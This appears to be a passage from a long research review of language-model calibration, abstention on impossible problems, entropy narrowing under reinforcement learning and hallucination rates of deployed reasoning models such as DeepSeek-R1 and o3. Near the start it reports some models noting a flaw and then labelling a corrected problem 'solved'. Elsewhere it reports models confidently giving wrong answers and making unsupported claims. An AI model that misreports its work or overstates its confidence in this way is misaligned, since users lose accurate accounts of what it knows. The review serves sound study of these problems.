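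Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 impossible problems, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 7 and Claude Sonnet 5 rejected 3. Skill at mechanics didn't fully explain the differences. GPT-5.5 solved fewer of the 25 ordinary problems than Opus 4.8 (16 versus 19) but rejected 28 of the impossible ones.

Three other recent models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, missed a total of 12 impossible problems. All 12 responses stated the flaw, but in 11 of them the model then solved a corrected problem and labelled the original "solved". For example, one problem described a loaded beam whose left end must lift, but gave a gauge reading that showed the end moving down. Fable 5.1 pointed out the contradiction, ignored the gauge reading and solved the rest.

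Software that read only the label would miss the warning that an engineer would see in the full response. Under AbstentionBench's broader definition, many of these responses would probably count as successful abstentions, because a model can correct a false premise and then answer. Rates from the two studies therefore aren't comparable.

The choice of labels also affected the results. In a later run, Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 5 then rejected all 30 impossible problems, compared with 12 under the original labels in the same round. Opus 4.8 rose from 9 to 30, but the number of solvable problems it got right fell from 24 to 19. Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in earlier runs with the original labels, so the score from a single run can be misleading even with the same prompt.

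Models that do well on impossible mechanics problems may not abstain well elsewhere. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight current models at high reasoning effort on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic research. Every question included an option to abstain. One version offered a correct answer, and the other replaced it with a wrong one.

Removing the correct answer raised abstention by only 5 points on average, and the change was statistically significant for only two models. Models differed far more in how often they abstained when the correct answer was available, from 0% to 63%. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had rejected every impossible mechanics problem, abstained on 0.2% of these questions. The model listed as ChatGPT Astra abstained on 63% of them, and its rate rose by 11 points when the correct answer was missing.

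This test also depends on knowledge. A model that doesn't know a finding about Arctic ecology can't easily tell whether the right answer is among the options, whereas the mechanics problems contain the evidence that they are impossible. One model may abstain more often than another because it is more cautious, even if neither is good at spotting that the right answer is missing.

Results also vary within mathematics and logic. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) tests models on 274 problems with missing or conflicting premises, and gives credit for abstaining, asking a question or answering conditionally. Several models handled problems with a missing number better than those with a disrupted qualifying phrase. No model did well on all six types of alteration.

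The gap between reasoning models and ordinary ones is harder to track than these scores. Tsvilodub and colleagues still found a gap in open models in 2026, but neither the mechanics study nor the Arctic study compared a leading model with a matched version that didn't reason. Some of the latest reasoning models can abstain even without a warning that a problem may be flawed, but we don't know whether they would abstain more without their reasoning training.

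## Comparisons of released models on stated confidence

Reasoning models often state more confidence than their accuracy justifies, but in most published comparisons ordinary models overstate theirs by more. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four reasoning models, with no ordinary models for comparison, and found that they often reported over 85% confidence in wrong answers. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts and found the reasoning models better calibrated in 33 of 36 settings.

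Two other studies add evidence on each side. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, and *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) looked at four OpenAI reasoning models.

| Study | Models | Questions | Form of stated confidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and colleagues | 4 reasoning | Science, general knowledge, obscure facts | Number from 0 to 100 | Often above 85%, even for wrong answers |
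| Yoon and colleagues | 6 reasoning, 4 ordinary | Trivia, maths, other academic subjects | One of ten phrases, each with a probability range | Reasoning models better in 33 of 36 settings |
| Michael and colleagues | 5 reasoning, 6 ordinary | Six sets, including lifespan predictions | Number from 0 to 1 | Calibration error on lifespans: 0.037 for reasoning models, 0.150 for ordinary ones |
| Han and colleagues | 4 reasoning | Humanity's Last Exam, school maths | Percentage | Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam from 34% to 83% |

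### Calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam

The highest calibration errors come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert questions. Models are told to give an exact answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. The benchmark uses root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence bins. This measure gives large gaps more weight than the expected calibration error (ECE) does.

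*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, gives the accuracy and calibration error of the models below. The last column is 100% minus accuracy, which is roughly the calibration error a model would have if it always stated 100% confidence.

| Model | Type | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always 100% confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
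| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 2.7% | 89% | 97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Ordinary | 4.1% | 84% | 96% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Ordinary | 4.6% | 88% | 95% |
| o1 | Reasoning | 8.0% | 83% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text questions only) | Reasoning | 8.5% | 73% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 21.6% | 72% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | Reasoning | 25.3% | 50% | 75% |

The reasoning models have lower calibration errors, partly because they get more questions right. Gemini 2.5 Pro's error is 11 points below o1's, but only 6 points below what it would be if the model always stated 100% confidence. For GPT-5, that second gap is 25 points, so its stated confidence must often have been well under 100%.

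In August 2025, 28 of the 33 models on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had calibration errors of 70% or more. On the 2026 leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, eleven models with accuracy above 30% have calibration errors between 20% and 57%. An encyclopedia entry, *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning and 49% for GPT-5 Pro as of February 2026.

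Higher accuracy doesn't explain all of the improvement. Two models on the 2026 leaderboard have almost the same accuracy, 46.4% and 46.5%, but calibration errors of 51% and 20%. The first model's error is close to the 54% it would have if it always stated 100% confidence.

The choice of questions also exaggerates overconfidence. Contributors could submit a question only if leading models failed it. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and gets 20 wrong. On a benchmark made of only those 20 questions, the model would show 80% confidence and get every answer wrong. The bias should be strongest for the models used to filter the questions, but it also affects later models that make the same mistakes.

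Some of the reference answers may be wrong too. According to the encyclopedia entry, a 2025 FutureHouse investigation suggested that about 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. When the reference answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly and confidently would appear overconfident.

### Less confident without being better informed

OpenAI's o3 had a much lower calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam than the older o1. Han and colleagues examined whether o3's confidence had also become more informative. They also tested both models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that the models nearly always solve.

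| Model | Exam accuracy | Exam confidence | Exam calibration error | Error with random confidence | School maths confidence | School maths calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 45% | 100% | 4% |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 42% | 100% | 4% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 39% | 99% | 3% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 36% | 84% | 24% |

The researchers kept each model's answers but replaced its stated confidence with random numbers. This hardly changed o3's error, and a plot of its results showed no clear relation between confidence and accuracy. o3's error was low mainly because it stated lower confidence on average. On school maths, where o3 was right 97% of the time, its lower stated confidence made it the worst calibrated of the four models.

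o3's average confidence fell from 84% on school maths to 55% on the expert questions, so it reflected the difference in difficulty between the two sets. Within the harder set, its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones much less reliably.

### Why calibration error doesn't measure hallucination

The original preprint of *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes low accuracy combined with high calibration error as "indicative of hallucination". Kalai and colleagues object to this use of calibration error. In their example, a model that is always wrong and states 0% confidence is perfectly calibrated. A model that is always right but states 0% confidence never hallucinates, yet its calibration error is 100%.

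Accuracy and average confidence together are more informative than calibration error alone. For example, o1 was right 8% of the time and stated 93% confidence on average, so most of its answers must have been confident errors. Since the prompt requires an exact answer to every question, these results don't show how often a model would abstain without that instruction.

### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

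Yoon and colleagues compared pairs of 32-billion-parameter models, with each pair built on the same base model. They used 1,000 questions from each of six datasets, two of factual trivia and four of multiple-choice questions in maths and other academic subjects. The models stated their confidence by choosing one of ten phrases, from "Almost no chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%).

In the other three of the 36 comparisons, the ordinary model had a higher AUROC, so its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better. The paper's appendix contains a fourth exception, a maths set on which DeepSeek's distilled reasoning model had an ECE of 0.105, against 0.094 for its ordinary counterpart. The main results for QwQ and Qwen3 are identical to three decimal places on every set. This is probably a copying error, so the study may have main results for only five reasoning models.

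Even so, the results mostly favour the reasoning models, including on trivia, where reasoning adds little accuracy. On NonambigQA, a set of factual questions, GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its ordinary counterpart GLM-4 (57% against 64%) but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246), so its better calibration can't have come from higher accuracy.

The size of the advantage depends heavily on how the researchers asked for confidence. The table shows results on NonambigQA when the models chose a phrase and when they gave only a number.

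| Ordinary model → reasoning model | ECE, ten phrases | ECE, bare number | AUROC, bare number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.374 → 0.380 | 0.672 → 0.770 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.217 → 0.306 | 0.702 → 0.784 |
| EXAONE 3.5 → EXAONE Deep | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.357 → 0.330 | 0.647 → 0.796 |
| Qwen3, reasoning off → on | 0.403 → 0.226 | 0.379 → 0.380 | 0.659 → 0.725 |

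When models stated their confidence as bare numbers, three of the four reasoning models had no advantage in ECE, and GLM-Z1 was clearly worse than its counterpart. On the easier TriviaQA set, however, all four still had lower ECE with bare numbers. All four were also better at giving right answers more confidence than wrong ones. The finding that reasoning models better distinguish right answers from wrong ones is therefore more consistent than the finding that they are less overconfident.

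### What in the reasoning improves calibration

Yoon and colleagues attribute the advantage to "slow thinking", in which a model considers alternatives, checks its answer and backtracks. They tested this by editing R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning chains and asking the model again for an answer and a confidence. On NonambigQA, the original chains gave an ECE of 0.195. Removing phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" raised the ECE to 0.262, and removing the alternatives and backtracking raised it to 0.341. With no chain, it was 0.359.

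Ordinary models also improved when the prompt contained three examples of slow thinking. GLM-4's ECE on NonambigQA fell from 0.338 to 0.126, but the other two models improved much less. Prompting doesn't change a model's parameters, so a model can gain some of this benefit without reinforcement learning.

Reasoning models express doubt more often than ordinary models. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), a study of seven model families, found that reasoning models acknowledged uncertainty in 25% to 85% of responses, depending on the benchmark and model, compared with 4% to 28% for ordinary models. This fits the earlier theoretical point that right/wrong rewards can favour doubt that leads a model to correct its work. It is also evidence against the idea that reasoning training simply removes doubt.

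One comparison in Yoon and colleagues' results comes closer to testing the effect of the reward itself. The developer Skywork made OR1-Preview by training R1-Distill-Qwen further with reinforcement learning on maths and programming. ECE rose slightly on the two trivia sets, from 0.042 to 0.052 and from 0.195 to 0.219, about as much as it varied when the researchers resampled the questions. It fell on all four academic sets, where accuracy rose. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but it shows no clear sign that right/wrong rewards increased overconfidence.

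### Estimating lifespans

Michael and colleagues designed LifeEval to vary difficulty without changing the type of question. The model guesses a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables provide the actual probability.

Reasoning and ordinary models made almost equally good guesses, with average scores of 54.2% and 52.8% out of a possible 56.8%. But the reasoning models' average confidence was 53.5%, close to their score, while the ordinary models' was 66.5%. The correlation between stated and actual probability was 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for ordinary models. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 was also better calibrated than its ordinary model V3, with an expected calibration error of 0.031 compared with 0.124.

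This is strong evidence that reasoning can help a model estimate uncertainty, but the task suits reasoning unusually well. A model can work out that predicting a death to within a year is harder than predicting it to within twenty years. When asked for an obscure date, however, it has to judge whether its own memory is reliable, and it may have nothing to calculate from.

### Whether longer reasoning raises confidence too far

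Mei and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini. On GPQA's graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5%. On SimpleQA's obscure facts, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose by much more. Extra reasoning seems to have raised confidence in both cases, but accuracy rose by a comparable amount only on the science questions.

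The paper's abstract states that models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning, although ECE fell on average across its five datasets. Some of the support for the abstract's claim comes from questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort, where ECE rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. The models did become more confident in these wrong answers, but a test limited to wrong answers can't show whether confidence in right answers rose by more.

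Yoon and colleagues cut reasoning chains short at different points and found that calibration on trivia improved steadily as the models reasoned for longer, while accuracy changed little. Calibration didn't reliably improve further when they added the word "Wait" to finished chains to force the models to continue. Checking an answer may help at first, but reasoning longer about a fact the model doesn't know may only make its guess seem more plausible.

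Mei and colleagues gave each model's earlier reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to look for flaws. This improved calibration for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

### How difficulty can reverse a comparison

Two models can state exactly the same confidence and still compare differently on easy and hard questions. Suppose an ordinary model and a more accurate reasoning model both state 80% confidence in every answer:

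| | Accuracy, easy set | Confidence minus accuracy, easy set | Accuracy, hard set | Confidence minus accuracy, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 80% | 0 points | 20% | +60 points |
| Reasoning model | 95% | −15 points | 40% | +40 points |

A study using only the easy set would find the ordinary model perfectly calibrated and the reasoning model underconfident. With only the hard set, it would find both overconfident, the ordinary model more so. Neither model's stated confidence distinguishes hard questions from easy ones. The difference in calibration comes entirely from accuracy, so a reasoning model can look better calibrated when compared with a weaker ordinary model than with a stronger one.

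Released models adjust their stated confidence to the difficulty of the question, but not by enough. On LifeEval's hardest questions, the models Michael and colleagues tested stated 34.2% confidence on average when the actual probability was 9.6%. On the easiest, they stated 80.5% when the actual probability was 92.0%. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) reports the same pattern of overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on easy ones in Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. None of these three is a reasoning model, so the pattern doesn't require reasoning training.

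Besides difficulty, whether a question can be answered at all also matters. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested fifteen models and included questions whose answers nobody could know. The best-calibrated models were slightly underconfident on these, often stating 25% confidence but being right more often than that. Five of the fifteen models did worse overall than a test-taker who guessed at random and stated the correct odds. A model can state low confidence on an obviously unknowable question and still be overconfident when it gets an ordinary one wrong.

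Stated confidence may also reflect a model's willingness to commit to an answer more than its chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asked models for an answer and a confidence, then let them commit to the answer or abstain. In both reasoning and ordinary models, confidence was more closely related to that choice than to correctness. This could help explain why a model that settles on a wrong answer after a long chain of thought states high confidence.

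### The reward or the difficulty

In these comparisons, overconfidence is linked much more closely to hard questions than to right/wrong rewards. Reasoning and ordinary models are both overconfident on hard questions and can both be underconfident on easy ones. In most of these tests, reasoning models are less overconfident than their ordinary counterparts, whereas they should usually be more overconfident if the reward were the main cause.

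The comparisons can't rule out a smaller effect of the reward. Ordinary models have usually had preference tuning, which Michael and colleagues suggest may raise stated confidence if people prefer assured answers. A reasoning model could therefore compare well with an ordinary one even if its reward had made it more confident. Slow thinking could also hide such an effect by improving calibration. Damani and colleagues' controlled experiment, in which a right/wrong reward left a small model almost always certain, remains better evidence that the reward can contribute to overconfidence.

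Question difficulty can't fully explain the differences in stated confidence. On the same expert questions, average stated confidence was 93% for o1 and 55% for o3, though both are OpenAI reasoning models. Some part of training must have caused this difference, but OpenAI hasn't published enough about how it trained either model to show whether it was the reward.

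## Entropy measurements: how training narrows a model's answers

A model's stated confidence depends heavily on how researchers ask for it. They can instead put the same question to the model several times and check whether the answers agree. A model that knows a date should keep repeating it, while a model that is guessing may name a different date each time. This method works only if guesses vary, and reinforcement learning with right/wrong rewards tends to make a model's responses more alike. If its wrong answers also become more alike, researchers could mistake a repeated guess for knowledge.

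### Policy entropy

Researchers usually track this loss of variety with policy entropy ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model in training). Before writing each token, the model gives every possible next token v a probability π(v). The entropy at that point is

H = −Σ π(v) log π(v), summed over all possible tokens

Policy entropy is the average of H over the tokens in each response and then over the prompts. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. H is 0.69 nats if the only two possible tokens are equally likely, and 0.06 nats if one has a 99% chance and the other 1%.

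Rewarding correct samples lowers entropy because training can only reinforce what the model already produces. Suppose a problem has several valid solution methods, and a group of 16 responses contains eight successes by method A, two by method B and six failures. Every success has the same advantage, so method A gets four times as much reinforcement as method B. A valid method that does not appear in the group gets no reinforcement and may lose probability as method A gains it. Method A will probably appear more often in the next group.

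*CE-GPPO* (2025) derives an approximate formula for how one training step changes the entropy at a given token:

ΔH ≈ −η × Cov(log π, π × A)

Here η is the step size, A is the advantage, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when likely tokens also tend to have high advantages. For example, a model might choose between two tokens with probabilities of 70% and 30%. Training that raises the likelier token to 80% lowers entropy from 0.61 to 0.50, while training that raises the other token to 40% increases entropy to 0.67. Entropy therefore falls when training rewards the tokens the model already prefers.

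### How quickly entropy falls

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths and programming. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps, rising to 94% and 93% by step 800. The covariance between a token's probability and the change in its logit stayed mostly positive throughout, which explains why entropy kept falling.

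They also found that one curve fitted the results closely:

R = −a × exp(H) + b

R is performance on test problems, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and training set. Since entropy can't go below zero, performance can't exceed b − a. (A summary box in the paper puts b inside the exponential, but the main equation and the stated ceiling don't.) If a were 0.2 and b were 0.6, for example, accuracy would be about 6% at an entropy of 1 nat, 27% at 0.5 and 40%, the maximum, at zero.

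Cui and colleagues conclude that a model trades entropy for performance. The fit alone can't establish this, because entropy and performance both change steadily during training. They also describe the low-entropy models as overly confident, but a model that always gives the same correct answer has almost no entropy without being overconfident. They measured entropy on training prompts in maths and programming, so their results don't show how varied a model's answers to factual questions would be.

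### Tests of the explanation

If likely tokens with high advantages drive the collapse, restraining their updates should prevent it. Cui and colleagues tested this with KL-Cov, which penalizes changes in the probabilities of the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to the experiment from the training library they used, once entropy under ordinary GRPO had levelled off, entropy with KL-Cov was still more than ten times as high. The 32-billion-parameter model averaged 52.2 on seven maths benchmarks with KL-Cov and 45.8 without it.

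This supports the covariance explanation, but it also shows that the fitted curve applies only to training without such interventions. With KL-Cov, the model did better while keeping more of its entropy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found no consistent relationship between entropy and accuracy across runs with very different entropy levels.

DAPO changes a different part of GRPO, the clipping that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. With the 20% limit that Cui and colleagues used, a token at 1% can rise to only 1.2%, while a token at 80% can rise to 96%. This makes it hard for a rare but useful token to become likely. DAPO raises the upper limit, and *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that this prevents entropy collapse but that performance still stalls later.

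Clipping can change entropy even when the reward contains no information. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) reports that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on random rewards, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. The paper's theory indicates that the direction without clipping depends on how uneven the model's probabilities are at the start. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that the upper clipping limit lowers entropy while the lower limit raises it. Part of the narrowing therefore comes from the algorithm rather than from rewarding only correct answers.

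### Disagreement as a sign of guessing

Self-consistency, the simplest way to measure doubt from repeated answers, is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, uses the whole distribution of answers. A judge, often another language model, first groups answers with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The entropy formula then uses each group's share of the samples instead of token probabilities.

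Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, convert semantic entropy into a confidence between 0 and 1 by calculating exp(−entropy). For ten samples, the measures work out as follows:

| How the ten answers split | Self-consistency | Semantic entropy (nats) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2 and 1 | 40% | 1.28 | 0.28 |
| 9 and 1 | 90% | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| All alike | 100% | 0 | 1 |

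None of these measures uses the correct answer. If a model names the same wrong birthday ten times, its confidence is 1, just as it would be for the right date.

Yu and colleagues point out that a right/wrong reward does nothing to prevent a model's wrong answers from converging, because a wrong answer earns 0 whether or not it matches the others. But the reward doesn't directly teach a model to repeat its mistakes. When a group of responses includes a correct one, training makes the wrong ones less likely, and when every response is wrong, GRPO makes no update. On questions a model never gets right, its guesses can therefore converge only through training on other questions.

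Even if guesses converge, a detector may work with a different cut-off. Suppose it flags any answer with a semantic entropy above 0.6. Before training, a right answer has an entropy of 0.5 and a wrong one has 1.2. If training lowers these to 0.1 and 0.4, the detector misses the wrong answer, but a cut-off of 0.2 would catch it. AUROC, which depends only on how the answers rank, would stay the same. If both entropies fall to zero, no cut-off can separate the answers, and AUROC drops.

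*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models whose entropy collapsed more severely were also more miscalibrated. The miscalibration could reflect a shift in the scale of the models' confidence or a real loss of information about which answers are correct, and AUROC is needed to distinguish the two.

### Varied wording, identical answers

Policy entropy can't stand in for disagreement between final answers. A model might have many ways to phrase and order its working but nearly always reach the same result. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, measured both kinds of entropy by sampling 32 responses to each maths question from models before and after RLVR. Two of their comparisons were ProRL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained from one of DeepSeek's distilled models, and a 32-billion-parameter model trained with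 DAPO:

| Model | Accuracy | Token entropy | Entropy of final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL | 54.5% → 65.4% | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 |
| DAPO, 32B | 43.0% → 61.3% | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 |

In both models, individual tokens became less predictable while the final answers became more alike. Answer entropy fell in every comparison Wu and colleagues made, but token entropy fell in only some. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a similar example in which the entropy of solution strategies fell by 0.63 nats while token entropy rose by 0.42. Keeping token entropy high therefore doesn't necessarily keep a model's answers varied.

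However, the fall in answer entropy doesn't establish that wrong answers converged, because entropy can also fall when accuracy rises. Suppose five of ten samples are correct and the other five are all different, giving an answer entropy of 1.50. If training raises the number of correct samples to eight and the remaining two still differ from each other, the entropy falls to 0.64. This drop is a fair sign that the model has become more reliable.

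Wu and colleagues also tested factual questions, where guessing matters most, by sampling 2,048 answers to each of 433 SimpleQA questions. ProRL's starting model gave the correct answer at least once on 101 questions. After training, ProRL did so on 78, having gained 3 questions and lost 26. ProRL may have been repeating a narrower set of guesses, with fewer chances of hitting the right answer by luck, but it may also have lost some knowledge. Wu and colleagues found smaller losses in the larger models they tested.

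### Detection before and after training

Yu and colleagues' experiment is the closest to a direct test. They trained three instruction-tuned models with a right/wrong reward on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, without any supporting text. They then sampled 16 answers to each test question and calculated their semantic entropy. AUROC here is the chance that a question the model usually gets right has lower semantic entropy than one it usually gets wrong. The fourth column averages results on three datasets not used for training, and the last covers all four datasets.

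| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, other sets | Calibration error, all sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8% → 30.8% | 0.705 → 0.809 | 0.762 → 0.753 | 0.173 → 0.186 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.6% → 25.5% | 0.841 → 0.837 | 0.770 → 0.764 | 0.259 → 0.258 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.6% → 30.7% | 0.775 → 0.794 | 0.733 → 0.732 | 0.201 → 0.206 |

Detection hardly got worse. AUROC rose substantially for Llama on new questions from HotpotQA, the training dataset. Averaged over the other three datasets, it fell by less than 0.01 for every model. Average calibration error also changed little, rising slightly for two models and falling slightly for the third, although Yu and colleagues say in their abstract that right/wrong rewards degrade calibration. They also tried four other measures of agreement, and average AUROC rose in eight of the twelve comparisons.

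Llama's result on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, came closest to the problem the theory describes. Accuracy stayed at 45%, but AUROC fell from 0.736 to 0.696 and calibration error rose from 0.119 to 0.169. This was the largest fall in AUROC among the twelve model-dataset pairs, so it may be partly chance.

These models gave short answers without long reasoning chains, and their training was brief. Qwen's accuracy on HotpotQA rose by only two points, so training may have changed its answers too little to test the concern. A model that reasons for thousands of tokens and is trained for thousands of steps could behave differently.

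Yu and colleagues also tested a reward that depends on agreement between samples. A correct response earns the usual point plus a bonus, which is larger when other samples agree with it. A wrong response earns only a bonus, which is larger when other samples disagree with it. In a group of eight with five wrong answers, each wrong answer earns the full bonus if all five differ, but only 43% of it if they are identical. Average AUROC across the four datasets was higher with this reward than with the right/wrong reward, at 0.834 versus 0.767 for Llama, 0.868 versus 0.782 for Qwen and 0.805 versus 0.748 for Mistral.

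The improvement came with lower accuracy for Llama on HotpotQA, at 27.0% instead of 30.8%. But it indicates that training can make disagreement a much better sign of error. In these models, the right/wrong reward mostly didn't produce that improvement, though it did little to weaken the existing signal.

After right/wrong training, the confidence that Damani and colleagues' model stated on HotpotQA was uninformative, but the average probability it gave to the tokens of its answer helped separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.72. These probabilities were far too high. Their calibration error was 0.36, and since 63% of answers were correct, they must have averaged close to 99%. The model was nearly certain of every answer by this measure, so the useful information was in tiny differences. Damani and colleagues didn't report the same measure for the model before training,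 so the AUROC could have been higher or lower then.

Repeated sampling also still helps predict whether an answer is correct in models that write long reasoning chains. On maths tasks in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), self-consistency had an average AUROC of 0.71 to 0.79, depending on the number of samples. Combining it with stated confidence raised this to 0.84 to 0.88. These figures come from finished models, so they can't show whether reinforcement learning weakened the signal. There is still little direct evidence on that question for long-chain reasoning.

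This narrowing clearly hasn't eliminated disagreement between answers as a sign of error in leading models. Kalai and colleagues checked whether two answers from the same model agreed, and this removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors four such models made on plain SimpleQA questions. The check can't catch a wrong answer that a model gives twice, and many of the remaining errors were presumably of this kind.

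## Reports on deployed systems: hallucination rates since early 2025

Most experiments that vary the reward used small open models. For deployed products, the main evidence is the hallucination rates that developers and outside testers have published since early 2025. The earliest reports made some reasoning models look worse than their predecessors. Later reports are harder to interpret because a model's hallucination rate can rise even while it gives fewer wrong answers.

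### DeepSeek-R1's summaries

Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from a client's documents, had R1 and DeepSeek's ordinary model V3 summarise the same articles. Vectara's detector, HHEM, scored how well each article supported its summary. According to Vectara's *DeepSeek-R1 hallucinates more than DeepSeek-V3*, HHEM classed 14.3% of all the summaries R1 wrote as hallucinated, compared with 3.9% of all those V3 wrote.

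The size of the gap depends on the judge. When Vectara used pairs of language models as judges, the rates were 3.1% to 4.4% for R1 and 2.0% to 3.0% for V3, which made R1's rate about one and a half times V3's rather than nearly four times. The typical R1 summary was almost as well supported as the typical V3 summary, with median HHEM scores of 0.91 and 0.93 out of 1. But R1's scores varied much more, so more of its summaries fell below the cut-off.

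Vectara's *Why does Deepseek-R1 hallucinate so much?* looks at what R1 was adding. One article said only that a comedian and a rapper host *Weekly Idol*, and R1 called it a South Korean television show. That is true, but it isn't in the article. Vectara calls such an addition a "benign" hallucination, because it agrees with common knowledge and a reader would accept it. Five people then checked the summaries of 50 articles for which HHEM had flagged one model's summary but not the other's:

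| Model | Hallucinated | Benign | Not benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 of 50 | 33 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19 of 50 | 7 | 12 |

Nearly all of R1's excess hallucinations were benign additions. These counts aren't rates for the whole test, because Vectara picked only articles on which the detector separated the two models. They help explain why the judges disagreed. A simple language-model judge matched the human verdict on 14% of the R1 summaries, compared with 88% for HHEM. Vectara attributes the language model's low score to benign additions that it missed. Vectara has a commercial interest in its own detector, but the human readers mostly agreed with it about R1.

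HHEM also gave the reasoning model a higher hallucination rate in three other pairs of models. The gap was small for two Gemini models (1.8% against 1.3%) and large for two Qwen models (16.1% against 3.0%). In the third pair, HHEM gave o1 a rate of 2.4% and GPT-4o a rate of 1.5%, but every pair of language-model judges gave o1 the lower rate.

Vectara then inserted R1's reasoning into V3's prompt and had V3 write the summaries. V3's rate was 3.3%, slightly below its usual 3.9%, and simply telling V3 to think step by step lowered it to 1.5%. R1's reasoning didn't lead V3 to add more unsupported details. R1's own unsupported details seem to come from how it turns its reasoning into a summary. Vectara suspects that something in R1's training is the cause but doesn't identify it.

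### o3 and o4-mini on questions about people

OpenAI (2025) published its system card for o3 and o4-mini in April of that year. One of its tests, PersonQA, asks about publicly available facts about people. OpenAI compared both models with the older o1, on PersonQA and on SimpleQA:

| Model | PersonQA accuracy | PersonQA hallucination rate | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
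| o1 | 47% | 16% | 47% | 44% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 49% | 51% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 20% | 79% |

The card doesn't give a denominator for the hallucination rate. It describes PersonQA as measuring accuracy on attempted answers, but then right and wrong answers should add up to 100%. For o1 they add up to 63%. The figures make more sense if accuracy is a share of all questions. The hallucination rate could still be a share of all questions or only of the attempted ones.

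Under either definition of the hallucination rate, o3 answered far more PersonQA questions than o1, and most of the additional answers were wrong. If the rate is a share of all questions, o1 abstained on 37% and o3 on 8%, so o3 gave 29 more answers per hundred questions, 12 right and 17 wrong. If the rate is a share of attempted answers, o3 gave about 32 more per hundred questions, 12 right and 20 wrong.

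This agrees with OpenAI's explanation that o3 "tends to make more claims overall" and so makes more correct claims and more incorrect ones. OpenAI added that it needed more research to understand the cause. A test that measures only accuracy would have shown a 12-point improvement from o1 to o3 and missed the increase in incorrect claims.

OpenAI explained o4-mini's hallucinations differently, saying that smaller models know less about the world and so hallucinate more. Lack of knowledge can explain o4-mini's low accuracy but not all of its errors, because a model that knows less than o1 can limit its errors by abstaining more often. On both tests, o4-mini abstained less often than o1.

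### Adding to a document and misremembering a person

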